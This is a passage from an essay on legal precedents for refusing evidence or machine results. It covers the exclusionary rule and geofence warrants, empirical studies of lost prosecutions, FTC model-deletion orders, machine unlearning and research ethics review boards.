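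- The officer who applied for it lied or was reckless about the truth.
- The magistrate approved it without really considering it.
- The application contained almost no supporting facts.
- The warrant was so obviously defective that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

The majority opinion did not address any of these. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, also states that the exception will almost certainly apply. The Fourth Circuit has not yet ruled. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026), a legal news report of 20 October, says the court has scheduled a new argument.

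Kagan answered Alito that *Leon* itself allows courts to decide whether police broke the law before considering good faith, partly to guide officers in future. Ruling on legality first matters most for new technology. Officers can reasonably rely on an untested kind of warrant until a court rules on whether it is legal, and if courts always decide such cases on good faith, they will never make that ruling. Meanwhile, use of the technique can spread. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

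A change in where Google stores data stopped these searches before the exclusionary rule did. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* therefore suggests that the decision may have little practical effect. NC Criminal Law expects a larger effect because many other companies still collect location data. It gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep customers' locations.

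### Weighing each case, and never weighing

Canadian judges have more freedom to consider the particular case. Under *R v Grant* (2009), they ask how serious the police misconduct was, how badly it affected the rights of the accused, and how much society would gain from a trial on all the evidence. They exclude the evidence if admitting it would damage the reputation of the justice system. In that case, the Supreme Court of Canada admitted a loaded revolver that Donnohue Grant was carrying, although he had told Toronto police about it while they were unlawfully detaining him. This test can spare a court from throwing out a murder case over a small mistake, but police can't easily predict the result, so it does less to deter misconduct. By contrast, the United Nations Convention against Torture requires countries to keep statements made under torture out of all legal proceedings, except to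 prove, in a case against the torturer, that the statement was made. The ban has a reliability reason as well as a social one, since people under torture will say whatever might make it stop, but judges may not make an exception because the crime was terrible or the statement turned out to be true.

### How many cases the rule loses

In 1926, Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, wrote, "The criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered." In the 1970s, researchers began counting how often this happens, and by 1983 they were arguing about the answer in front of the Supreme Court.

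The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, examined 2,804 cases from 38 federal prosecutors' offices in July and August 1978. According to *Impact of the Exclusionary Rule on Federal Criminal Prosecutions* (1979), 11% of the defendants whom prosecutors took to court filed a Fourth Amendment motion to suppress evidence. Of the cases prosecutors declined, only 0.4% were declined because of an unlawful search.

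The National Institute of Justice reached a very different conclusion about California. It found that prosecutors there rejected 4,130 felony arrests between 1976 and 1979 because of search problems, and it called this a major impact. These arrests were 4.8% of all the felony arrests that prosecutors rejected, twelve times the federal rate.

Davies (1983), in *A Hard Look at What We Know (and Still Need to Learn)*, objected that this was a percentage of the wrong total. Measuring how often the rule frees suspects requires dividing by all felony arrests, including those that prosecutors pursued. Prosecutors rejected 0.8% of all felony arrests because of search problems. Both percentages can be correct if prosecutors rejected about one felony arrest in six for any reason.

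The figures for drug cases were even further apart. In two Los Angeles County offices, the institute found that prosecutors had rejected 29% and 32.5% of felony drug arrests because of searches. Davies put the statewide rate at 2.4% for felony drug arrests and less than 0.3% for non-drug felonies. Some people who cited the institute's study also misreported it. A brief to the Supreme Court from former members of a federal task force on violent crime said prosecutors had rejected 71.5% of California drug cases, but that figure was the share of search-related rejections that involved drugs.

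The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, also quoted the federal figures selectively. He told the justices that prosecutors won convictions in more than 84% of cases where a judge had denied a motion to suppress evidence, but in only about half of those where a judge had granted one. Davies pointed out that the Solicitor General hadn't mentioned how rarely judges granted these motions. Defendants won them in 1.3% of federal prosecutions, so the government lost at most about 1% of its cases this way.

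Nardulli (1983), in *The Societal Cost of the Exclusionary Rule*, followed about 7,500 cases through the criminal courts of nine counties in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Defendants tried to suppress physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69% of all cases. Prosecutors lost 46 cases because a judge suppressed physical evidence, a confession or an identification. Most of the 46 involved first offenders or crimes that would have brought less than six months in jail. No judge granted a motion to suppress in a case of murder, rape or robbery.

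| Study | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **General Accounting Office** | Federal cases that prosecutors declined | 0.4% because of a search |
| **National Institute of Justice** | California felony arrests that prosecutors rejected | 4.8% because of a search |
| **Davies** | All California felony arrests | 0.8% rejected by prosecutors because of a search; about 2.35% lost at any stage |
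| **Nardulli** | Cases in nine county courts | Under 0.6% lost under three exclusionary rules |

Nardulli's counties were all medium-sized, and big cities might be different, so Nardulli (1987) repeated the analysis with 2,759 cases from Chicago in *Societal Costs of the Exclusionary Rule Revisited*. The rate there was 1.77%, compared with 0.69% in the earlier counties. Many of the defendants who went free had already spent time in jail and probably wouldn't have served much more if convicted.

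I think Davies was right about which percentage to use. In *Leon*, Justice White cited Davies's estimates but replied that the small percentages hid a large absolute number of released felons. The California prosecutors' rejections alone came to about a thousand a year. White's point is fair, but it gives little support to the exception he was creating. Davies had warned that an exception for faulty warrants would save only a negligible share of the lost arrests, since police make most of the problematic searches without a warrant. Researchers who later studied search warrants in seven cities found that motions to suppress succeeded against fewer than 1% of the main warrants.

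The harm from a lost case also depends on what the released person does next. The National Institute of Justice found that 981 of the 2,141 people whom California prosecutors let go because of problems with searches in 1976 and 1977 were rearrested within two years. These rearrests included 1,270 for felonies. But the institute had no comparison group of similar people whom prosecutors had taken to court. Many such defendants would have received short sentences or probation and might have been rearrested just as often.

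All these counts are incomplete. The institute included a case only if prosecutors recorded the search as their main reason for rejecting it, and it had no data on arrests that officers never made because they were unsure about a search. Nardulli acknowledged that a defence lawyer may trade a promising motion for a lighter plea bargain, which the court file would not show, though he doubted that this happened often. Davies thought the counts also overstated the losses, because some of the lost arrests were never going to produce a conviction. The officers had only wanted to seize drugs or harass somebody.

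A count of lost cases can't measure deterrence either. If the rule worked perfectly, police would make no unlawful searches and prosecutors would lose no cases over them. Prosecutors would also lose few cases if judges hardly ever granted motions to exclude evidence, and then the rule might have no effect. The low figures are still good evidence that the rule does little harm to prosecutions.

### Whether police search less

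*Mapp* let researchers compare police behaviour before and after the rule. Dallin Oaks, the law professor whose 1970 study found little support for deterrence, examined records from Cincinnati. Arrests, convictions and seizures for offences such as gambling and drug possession showed no clear sign that police had changed what they did. But such records mostly cover searches that found something. An officer who illegally searches a man and finds nothing usually lets him go, so a large fall in these searches might not appear in the data.

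Police can also respond by changing their testimony rather than how they search. Columbia law students studied drug cases in New York, where courts had admitted unlawfully obtained evidence until *Mapp* in 1961. After the ruling, officers testified much more often that a suspect had dropped the drugs on the ground when he saw them coming. Officers don't need a warrant to pick up drugs dropped in the street. The students couldn't prove that any particular officer was lying, but suspects had no obvious reason to start dropping drugs more often after the ruling.

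In 1963 Stuart Nagel surveyed police chiefs, prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and civil rights advocates. The National Institute of Justice reports that he found a marked drop in police effectiveness in the states that *Mapp* had forced to adopt the rule. His survey measured what people in the system believed, and many of them had a stake in the argument. In 1976 the Supreme Court reviewed the research in *United States v. Janis* and concluded that nobody on either side had yet established whether the rule deters police.

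Two economists later tried to measure the effect on crime. When the Court decided *Mapp*, twenty-four states allowed unlawfully obtained evidence and twenty-four already excluded it, so the economists could use the second group as a comparison. They expected police in the states that had to change to search less and turn to methods the police considered less effective, which would increase crime. Their data supported this prediction.

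The comparison is better than a before-and-after study, because anything that raised crime across the whole country should have affected both groups. But it can't rule out causes that affected one group more than the other. Crime was beginning a long rise in the early 1960s, and states such as New York and Ohio, which had to change their rules, might have seen a larger increase anyway. The study also doesn't separate unlawful searches from lawful ones, and officers who are unsure about the rules may give up some searches that a judge would have allowed.

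Critics of the rule sometimes cite both the studies that found no deterrence and the one that found more crime, but these findings are hard to reconcile. If crime rose because police made fewer searches, then the rule did change police behaviour, and the dispute is about whether the change was worth it. Something else must explain most of the increase if the rule didn't change police behaviour. More recent economic work hasn't settled this. *The Exclusionary Rule Revisited* (2022) is a theoretical model in which stricter exclusion can even lead to more searches, and it doesn't estimate how police actually respond.

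### Trying to ignore evidence

Jurors sometimes hear inadmissible evidence because a witness blurts it out, and a judge who suppresses evidence may also have to decide the verdict. Risinger mentions an old objection that exclusionary rules make no sense when the same judge does both.

A 2006 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 experiments on jurors. In a typical experiment, volunteers read or watch a trial. Some of them learn of evidence that the judge then tells them to disregard, and the researchers compare their verdicts with those of people who never heard it. Across the experiments, this evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and the judge's instruction didn't remove the effect. Jurors were better at disregarding the evidence when the judge gave a reason for excluding it.

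Whether jurors disregard inadmissible evidence depends partly on whether it was excluded as unreliable or for a social reason. In a 1997 experiment, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave mock jurors a murder case that included a wiretapped conversation in which the defendant incriminated himself. Jurors largely ignored the tape when told it was inadmissible because it was hard to make out, but it still influenced those told it was inadmissible because police had recorded it illegally. The jurors seem to have cared more about reaching the right verdict than about following the rule.

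Inadmissible information can influence even judges, who have more training and practice than jurors. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested judges in a series of experiments published in 2005. Each judge decided a short written case, and only some received a version containing inadmissible information. The information influenced their decisions when it came from settlement talks or a private conversation between a lawyer and client, or when it described the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped. Even judges who had just ruled the information inadmissible were influenced by it.

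The judges did much better with two problems from criminal procedure. They could ignore a confession that police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. They could also judge probable cause without being swayed by what a search had found. Judges who decided in advance whether to approve a search gave similar answers to those who ruled on the same search after learning that it had turned up evidence. This is encouraging for the exclusionary rule, since a judge hearing a motion to suppress nearly always knows that the police found something.

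The experiments can't show how judges behave in court. A judge reading about an imaginary suspect doesn't have to release anybody, and newspapers won't report the decision. The jury experiments have a similar weakness, and many left out the discussion among jurors, in which one might remind the others to follow the judge's instructions.

### Facts that remain available

The letters in *Weeks*, the papers in *Silverthorne*, the gun in *Grant* and the map of where Chatrie's phone had been were all easy to understand. Judges considered excluding them only because of how officials had obtained them. If police instead fed lawfully obtained records into a neural network, and it identified a suspect in a way that nobody could follow, the suspect's motion to suppress would fail because there was no unlawful search. His lawyer would have to challenge the result under the separate rules on whether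 machine evidence is reliable.

As Holmes remarked in *Silverthorne*, the exclusionary rule never puts a fact permanently out of reach. If police can find the same gun lawfully, they can use it, and the rule deters illegal searches because it leaves them that alternative. A ban on results that nobody can explain would often leave no alternative, since people usually use an opaque model because no other method finds the same pattern. For example, no explainable method would let a doctor predict schizophrenia as well as Deep Patient did.

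The precedent shows that a legal system can exclude evidence that everyone knows to be true for more than a century and lose only a small share of its cases. It supports refusing a machine result when somebody broke the law to produce it, for example by taking the data that trained the model. That argument would apply equally to a model that people could easily understand.

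## Deleting models built on unlawfully obtained data

A regulator can make a company erase data it collected unlawfully. But if the company has already trained a model on the data, erasing the data does not change the model. In the invented fever example, a clinic could shred every patient record used to train the network, and the network would score new patients exactly as before.

Model deletion is an order to destroy a model as well as the unlawfully obtained data it was built on. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, introduced it in 2019. It is the closest thing machine learning has to the exclusionary rule, and its supporters use similar language. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that a company had to forfeit "the fruits of its deception", as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*.

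### The first two orders

Cambridge Analytica was a consulting company that profiled voters for political campaigns. In 2014 it worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, to collect data through a Facebook app. According to Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the project paid Facebook users a few dollars to answer a survey and share their profile data. Half refused to share the data at first, so the company added the promise, "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app then collected their Facebook user IDs, which connect people to their profiles.

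About 250,000 people took part. Kogan used their answers to train an algorithm that predicted someone's personality from the Facebook pages they had liked. He could then score the participants' friends, who had never seen the survey. The app had collected data on 50 to 65 million of them.

The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came from them "in whole or in part". The company had ten days after the order took effect to do this, and had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had finished. It could keep only what a government agency or the law required.

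Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and it used its customers' pictures to develop face-recognition technology of its own. According to the FTC, the feature came on automatically, and users outside three US states and the European Union couldn't turn it off. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, it had to destroy:

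- the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts, within 30 days
- face embeddings, which are strings of numbers describing a face, unless the user expressly agreed to them within 90 days
- any model developed "in whole or in part" with facial or other biometric data from Ever's users, within 90 days

The rule for models was stricter than the rule for embeddings. Everalbum could keep an embedding if the user agreed to it in time, but it had to delete the models even if users agreed. The rule for models also covered data from every Ever user, including those who could turn the feature off.

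### How the remedy compares with derivative evidence

A model trained on unlawfully obtained data resembles derivative evidence, or "fruit of the poisonous tree", because the company wouldn't have had quite the same model if it had obeyed the law. But the FTC's orders to delete such models leave out most of the limits that courts have placed on the exclusionary rule.

| | Derivative evidence | Models under the FTC's orders |
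| --- | --- | --- |
| **Whose behaviour should change** | Police | Companies that collect data |
| **Required connection** | The unlawful act led police to the evidence | The data went into the model, in any amount |
| **A lawful route to the same result** | Prosecutors can use the evidence | The company must destroy the model, but can train another lawfully |
| **Weak connection** | Prosecutors can use the evidence | No exception |
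| **Good faith** | Prosecutors can use the evidence | No exception |
| **What is left** | The evidence still exists and has other uses | Only copies that the company has a legal duty to keep |

The Everalbum order contains no exception for a model that the company would have built anyway. Some later orders are a little looser. In 2023 the FTC let Ring, which makes home security cameras, keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible.

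Deleting a model should deter a wrongdoer more strongly than excluding evidence does, because a company loses something it owns and paid for, while a police officer may lose little when a judge throws out evidence. But the loss can come late. The final order against Everalbum came more than four years after the company launched its face-grouping feature, and didn't require it to pay back what it had earned in that time. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy eighteen months before the order against it and didn't contest the case, so the order could deter only other companies.

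Deletion is also hard to verify, because a regulator can't see every copy of a file the way a judge can see that a jury never hears about an excluded gun. In late 2015 Facebook demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's affiliates delete the data. Kogan and one affiliate certified that they had, but other people or companies still had some of the data when the FTC brought its case.

### One unlawful record in a thousand

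Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because it requires deleting the whole model if any of its data were unlawfully obtained. He thinks deletion was reasonable for Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, whose specialised models seem to have drawn much of their value from the unlawful data. He objects that the wording would apply equally to a model that gained almost no value from such data.

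Suppose a company trains a diagnostic model on a million patient records, and 1,000 of them came from a hospital that had no right to share them. The model makes 10,000 mistakes in 100,000 diagnoses. If doubling the data would cut mistakes by a fifth, and the same pattern holds for small changes in the amount of data, a model trained without the 1,000 records would make about 10,003 mistakes. Under the FTC's wording, the company would still have to delete the original model.

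If the model is worth $10 million and every record contributes equally, the unlawful records account for $10,000 of its value. A penalty may need to exceed the gain, because regulators don't catch everyone. If they catch one company in ten, a $100,000 penalty would cancel the expected gain. A $10 million penalty would be the right size only if they caught one in a thousand.

The company might not lose the full $10 million, though. It still has 999,000 lawful records and can train a replacement. If that costs $500,000, the company loses $500,000 plus whatever the model would have earned in the meantime. This is much less than the model's value, but still fifty times the gain. Retraining is far more expensive for large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

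Counting records can also understate what they contributed. If the 1,000 unlawful records were the only examples of a rare disease, the model's ability to recognise that disease would come entirely from them. Opacity makes this contribution hard to trace. Police can usually explain how an unlawful search led them to a gun, but nobody can look at a neural network's weights and pick out the part that came from one hospital. The most direct way to measure the contribution is to retrain the model without the records and compare the two, but by then the company has a lawful replacement and doesn't need the old model.

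The objection is strongest for models trained on much of the internet. Wilf-Townsend calculates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the text reportedly used to train GPT-4. On the same figures, a 500-word blog post would be about one part in 20 billion, yet under a "no bad bytes" rule its unlawful use could force the company to delete the whole model. The post's author could demand a huge settlement for dropping the case, however little harm the company had done.

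In traditional disgorgement, a court takes from wrongdoers only the profit that came from the wrong. FTC officials have called model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", but Wilf-Townsend argues that the name doesn't fit, because deletion doesn't depend on how much the wrongdoer gained.

### Deciding case by case

Wilf-Townsend would have a court begin by estimating roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate. If not, the court would consider three more things:

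- **Culpability:** whether the company knew it was breaking the law, or had good reason to trust its supplier
- **Hardship:** how much deletion would hurt the company and the public, compared with the harm the model would do if it survived
- **Alternatives:** whether payment, filters on the model's output or further training would be enough

He compares the hardship question to cases where someone mistakenly builds partly on a neighbour's land. If the building crosses the line only slightly and would be expensive to move, courts usually let it stand and make the builder pay. Similarly, a company that had been assured the 1,000 patient records were lawful could keep its model and pay damages, provided the model didn't expose the patients. If the model could reveal their medical histories and nobody could prevent it, the case for deletion would be much stronger, even against an innocent company.

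Courts struggle to put a price on lost privacy, and deletion was supposed to avoid the need for one. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2025, objects that estimating how much the data contributed would bring that difficulty back.

Weighing hardship after the fact also weakens deterrence. The more valuable a company makes its model before getting caught, the more hardship it can claim deletion would cause. Letting a judge see what the police found before deciding whether to exclude it creates the same problem. Considering culpability reduces the problem, since a company that knowingly broke the law could still lose its whole model. It would also give companies a reason to check where their data come from, as long as courts don't accept ignorance as an excuse too readily.

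### Removing the data's influence without retraining

A cheaper remedy would be to take the unlawful data's influence out of the model and keep the rest. Researchers call this machine unlearning.

*Machine Unlearning*, by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes a method that a company has to set up before training. The company divides the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To remove a record, it retrains only the model that used it. With a million records in twenty equal parts, it would retrain on 50,000 records instead of a million. This works well if all 1,000 unlawful records are in the same part. If they were scattered at random, each part would contain about fifty of them, and the company would have to retrain all twenty models.

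Other methods adjust the weights of a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Wilf-Townsend cites MUSE, a 2024 benchmark on which such methods generally failed to stop models from leaking private information and could make them worse at other tasks. Such a leak may reveal to an outsider only that a particular text was in the training data.

Another reason for caution is that compressing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues took language models that had undergone unlearning and stored their weights less precisely, a common way to save memory. Where the unlearning method was designed to preserve the models' other abilities, they retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after it. The unlearning had changed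 the weights so slightly that rounding them largely undid it.

Unlearning isn't yet a reliable substitute for retraining a large language model. Whether this matters depends on the reason for the deletion order. A method that hides information without removing it isn't good enough to protect a patient whose records the model might reveal. But if the order is meant to take away the company's gain, and that gain was $10,000, a fine of that amount would do so without changing the model.

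### From unlawful data to harmful use

The FTC ordered model deletion in at least nine more settlements between 2021 and early 2025. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, argues that model deletion has grown into two remedies, one aimed at models because of where their data came from and the other at models because their use is harming people, even if the company collected all the data lawfully.

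She sees the change beginning with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. In 2023, the FTC alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent false matches. In one case, employees stopped a Black woman because the system had matched her to a picture of someone described as a white woman with blonde hair. The FTC's complaint was about how Rite Aid used the system, not how it had obtained the pictures. But the settlement required Rite Aid to destroy any models derived from those pictures, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

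Lee compares deletion for harmful use to a product recall. Car makers began recalling Takata airbags before anyone knew why they were rupturing, because it was enough to know that they were injuring people. For opaque models, this comparison works better than one with the exclusionary rule. A regulator that could not explain why a model kept misidentifying people could still withdraw it. But it would do so because the model's results were wrong, so the comparison does not support refusing accurate results. Recalls also allow smaller steps, such as a warning or a repair, before a product has to leave the market.

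Either kind of deletion can harm companies that did nothing wrong. Kaminski highlights Lee's point that one company may collect the data, another train the model and many others build products on it. Destroying the model might do little harm to the company that broke the law while shutting down the other companies' products.

### Where practice stands

Other authorities have adopted this remedy. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether customers would run short of money, because it was built on data about 40 million people who hadn't properly consented. A month earlier, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy regulators, had concluded in its opinion 28/2024 that national regulators may order a company to erase a model, depending on the circumstances, but should consider whether the order would be proportionate.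 Unlike the FTC's orders, the opinion allows an exception. Unlawful training need not affect the later use of a model that has become anonymous, meaning that its operation no longer involves personal data.

In the United States, companies have sometimes given up the data but kept the models trained on it. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings to improve its Alexa assistant. The agency barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to train models, but let it keep the models it already had. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors requires it to destroy the pirated book files it downloaded, but not its language models. A judge had ruled that training on the books was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Clarifai, an AI company that had used photos from the dating site OkCupid to develop face recognition, went further and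 deleted the models it had built on them.

The FTC may be moving away from deletion orders. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in March that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures". Nearly all the FTC's deletion orders came from settlements, and when Wilf-Townsend published his article in 2025, no court had ruled on the remedy. The agency can therefore abandon the remedy by no longer asking for it, whereas police and prosecutors can't abandon the exclusionary rule, because judges enforce it against them.

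## Review boards that stop research before it starts

A review board acts earlier than a court or the FTC, before anyone has done anything wrong. In the United States, federal rules call these committees institutional review boards (IRBs), and universities and hospitals run most of them.

The modern system of review boards grew out of the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see what the disease did without treatment. Its doctors told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. The study ended in 1972, after a news agency exposed it. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which made review boards a condition of federal health research money and set up a commission to write ethical principles. The commission's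 Belmont Report asked researchers to let people decide for themselves whether to take part (respect for persons), to keep risks in proportion to benefits (beneficence), and to share the burdens of research fairly (justice).

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), these principles were a foundation for the Common Rule, which the US health department and 15 other federal agencies adopted in 1991. The agencies revised it heavily in 2017, and new studies have had to follow the revised version since January 2019.

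### From submission to decision

A researcher starts by sending the board a protocol, a detailed plan of who will take part, what will happen to them and what they will be told. The federal rules, *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR), cover systematic investigations meant to produce general knowledge, if a federal agency runs or pays for them. Journalism doesn't count as research, so a reporter can ask people the same questions as a sociologist without a board's permission.

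The protocol then takes one of three routes, depending mainly on the risk.

| Route | Typical research | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Exempt** | Anonymous surveys, comparisons of ordinary teaching methods | Usually university staff, sometimes with a limited check by the board |
| **Expedited** | Listed types of minimal-risk research, small changes to approved studies | The chair or one or more experienced members, who can't refuse it |
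| **Full** | Everything else | A majority vote at a meeting of the board |

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people face in daily life or in a routine examination. Researchers used to decide for themselves whether their work was exempt. Katz (2007) reports in *Toward a Natural History of Ethical Censorship* that universities stopped allowing this around 2000 because federal officials saw it as a conflict of interest.

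A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has refused. The board can also suspend a study that unexpectedly causes serious harm.

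Section 46.111 of the regulation sets out what a board must find before it approves a study:

- The researchers have made the risks as small as sound research design allows.
- The risks are reasonable given the benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge.
- The choice of subjects is fair.
- The researchers will obtain and record informed consent, unless the board can waive it.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will monitor the data for safety and protect the subjects' privacy.
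- Vulnerable subjects, such as children and prisoners, have extra safeguards.

A board can waive consent if the study carries no more than minimal risk, the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the research couldn't practicably go ahead without it.

### Effects that boards may not count

The second criterion has a restriction that is important to Weinberger's comparison. Under section 46.111(a)(2), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The eCFR text gives effects on public policy as an example.

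Suppose an economist wants to interview restaurant workers about whether a higher minimum wage has reduced their hours. An employer might sack a worker for what she says in the interview, and the board has to count that risk. But the board is supposed to ignore the possibility that the published results might persuade a legislature to cut the minimum wage, even though a cut would hurt far more people, including her.

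Review boards count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, but they leave out the damage it might do once people apply it. If anything, this restriction favours research.

Review boards control how researchers acquire knowledge, but they have no authority to decide what a society should know. A board that refuses a dangerous experiment does not object to someone else getting the same answer safely, for example from existing medical records. Weinberger was right that boards hold back worthwhile research for a social reason, but that reason is to protect the people in the study.

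A hospital that wanted to test an opaque model like Deep Patient on its own patients would have to tell the board what would happen to someone the model wrongly labeled as likely to develop schizophrenia, whether the patients had agreed, and whether their records were secure. The board couldn't refuse the trial on the grounds that doctors might come to rely on predictions nobody understands, since that would be a long-range effect of applying the results. It could consider the model's opacity only if that made the trial riskier for the patients, for example because nobody could tell when the model was about to fail.

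Many models never go before a review board. The Common Rule doesn't cover research on records that can't readily be traced to a person, and it exempts research on identifiable health records if the federal health-privacy rules already cover that research. The Congressional Research Service lists the use of private information to develop AI as an issue on which Congress may want to consider stronger protection for the people in the data.

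In practice some boards do judge what society should know. In a 1985 paper, Stephen Ceci and two colleagues reported sending invented research proposals to 157 university boards. The proposals described the same treatment of subjects but differed in how politically sensitive their questions were. Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive ones, and the reason they gave most often was the political impact of the possible findings, even though the restriction on considering long-range effects was already in force. In interviews published thirty years later and cited in *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025), board members still described weighing long-term social harms.

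In one case Katz collected, the board at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Mormon church, blocked an anonymous questionnaire asking gay Mormons about their attitudes to the church. Another researcher took the same design to Idaho State University, where the board saw no problem. In another case, a board at a California State University campus stopped a study of admissions that might have revealed illegal affirmative action.

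Such decisions are a poor precedent for refusing machine results, because the boards went against their own instructions. The decisions also show a risk in having a committee weigh the social effects of a finding that doesn't exist yet. Its members have to guess what the finding will be and how people will use it, and their politics can easily influence both guesses.

Biosecurity offers a closer precedent. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of how researchers had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, because someone might use the information to start a pandemic. The board changed its mind a few months later after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers. The board had objected to the knowledge itself, but only because someone could misuse it in a specific way. Nobody could make a weapon from a prediction that a patient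 will develop schizophrenia, whether or not doctors can explain the prediction.

### Delays and contradictory decisions

*Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in the Australian state of New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in ethics review in 2012. The committees had them for 45 of those days and the researchers for the other 32, presumably to make changes. The averages ranged from 33 to 165 days.

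Evidence for the United States is thinner. Silberman and Kahn, in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, concluded that review burdens researchers but that nobody had enough data to estimate by how much, except for studies at several hospitals where each local board reviewed the same protocol. To avoid this duplication, the revised Common Rule has required a single board for most such studies since January 2020.

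Boards also contradict one another. Katz describes one board that objected when a Black researcher wanted to study only Black women in prison, and another that restricted a white researcher to white subjects because it thought questions about career hopes might upset Black subjects. Katz gathered these cases from colleagues and publications, so they can't show how often boards disagree this badly.

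The same caution applies to the critique by Morris and colleagues, who include a brain-imaging researcher, a psychologist, a neurobiologist and a psychiatrist. Several of their examples come from their own careers. Evan Morris wanted to be the first volunteer in his own study of how the brain responds to alcohol, with his students watching. The board asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and did not approve the study until the semester had ended. Peggy Mason hoped to test the nerves of students who had survived a lightning strike and were on campus only for a limited time, but she never got approval.

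In another case, a board overrode the wishes of the person it was protecting. Mason works with Kim, a law school graduate who can't feel touch or pain. She wanted her real name in the scientific papers about her, but one board insisted on calling her "AA". Morris and colleagues think this violated the Belmont Report's principle of respect for persons.

They suggest that boards find more harm as real abuses become rarer. In an experiment they cite, mock reviewers who saw fewer and fewer unethical proposals kept rejecting the same share, apparently by broadening their definition of unethical. As a remedy, they propose ten principles called the Mudd Code. Boards would finish reviews within about three weeks, deliberate in public and sign their criticisms. They would have to justify each demand by one of the three Belmont principles, and would leave alone any research no riskier than daily life.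 Each board would also gain a member to speak for the value of the science.

Universities can already make some of these changes. The federal rule requires review only for research with a federal connection, and institutions that apply it to all their research do so by choice. At the University of Nevada, Reno, the review board may adapt the federal criteria for minimal-risk research that no federal agency funds or regulates (*DHHS Regulations*, 2026).

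### Counting lives lost to delay

In 2011 Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider proposed a way to calculate how many people die when ethics rules slow a medical study. Their example was ISIS-2, an international trial from the 1980s that tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on about 17,000 heart attack patients. The two drugs together cut deaths sharply.

British doctors could enrol patients after merely mentioning that they would be taking part in research. American patients had to sign a form of 1,750 words. Britain recruited about 177 patients a month and the United States about 12. If the Americans had also recruited 177 a month, the trial would have finished roughly eight months earlier. Whitney and Schneider then multiplied four numbers:

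19,633 eligible US patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% more patients treated = about 6,500 lives

Their exact total was 6,538, slightly below what these rounded figures give. The 75% reflects the increase in eligible patients getting the drugs from before the trial to some years after it. Using the same method, Hunter calculates that a delay of 77 days, the average in New South Wales, would lead to 2,087 deaths.

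Hunter defends ethics review with three objections. The eight months came from the consent rules, and researchers should obtain informed consent whether or not a board makes them. ISIS-2 was an unusually successful trial for a very common disease, and delaying a trial of a drug that turns out not to work causes no deaths. Finally, researchers do other useful work while they wait for approval, so the total amount of research hardly changes.

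The point about consent is good, but it doesn't excuse all of the delay. A person having a heart attack is entitled to an explanation, though perhaps one shorter than 1,750 words. Whitney and Schneider acknowledged that they couldn't prove how much of the gap in recruitment the consent rules caused. They also agreed that few trials resemble ISIS-2, and meant their figure to show that such harms could be measured.

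Hunter's argument about researchers' time is weaker. A laboratory could complete the same number of trials every decade and still deliver each result two months late. Patients who fell ill during those two months would miss the treatment, even if the researchers had stayed busy.

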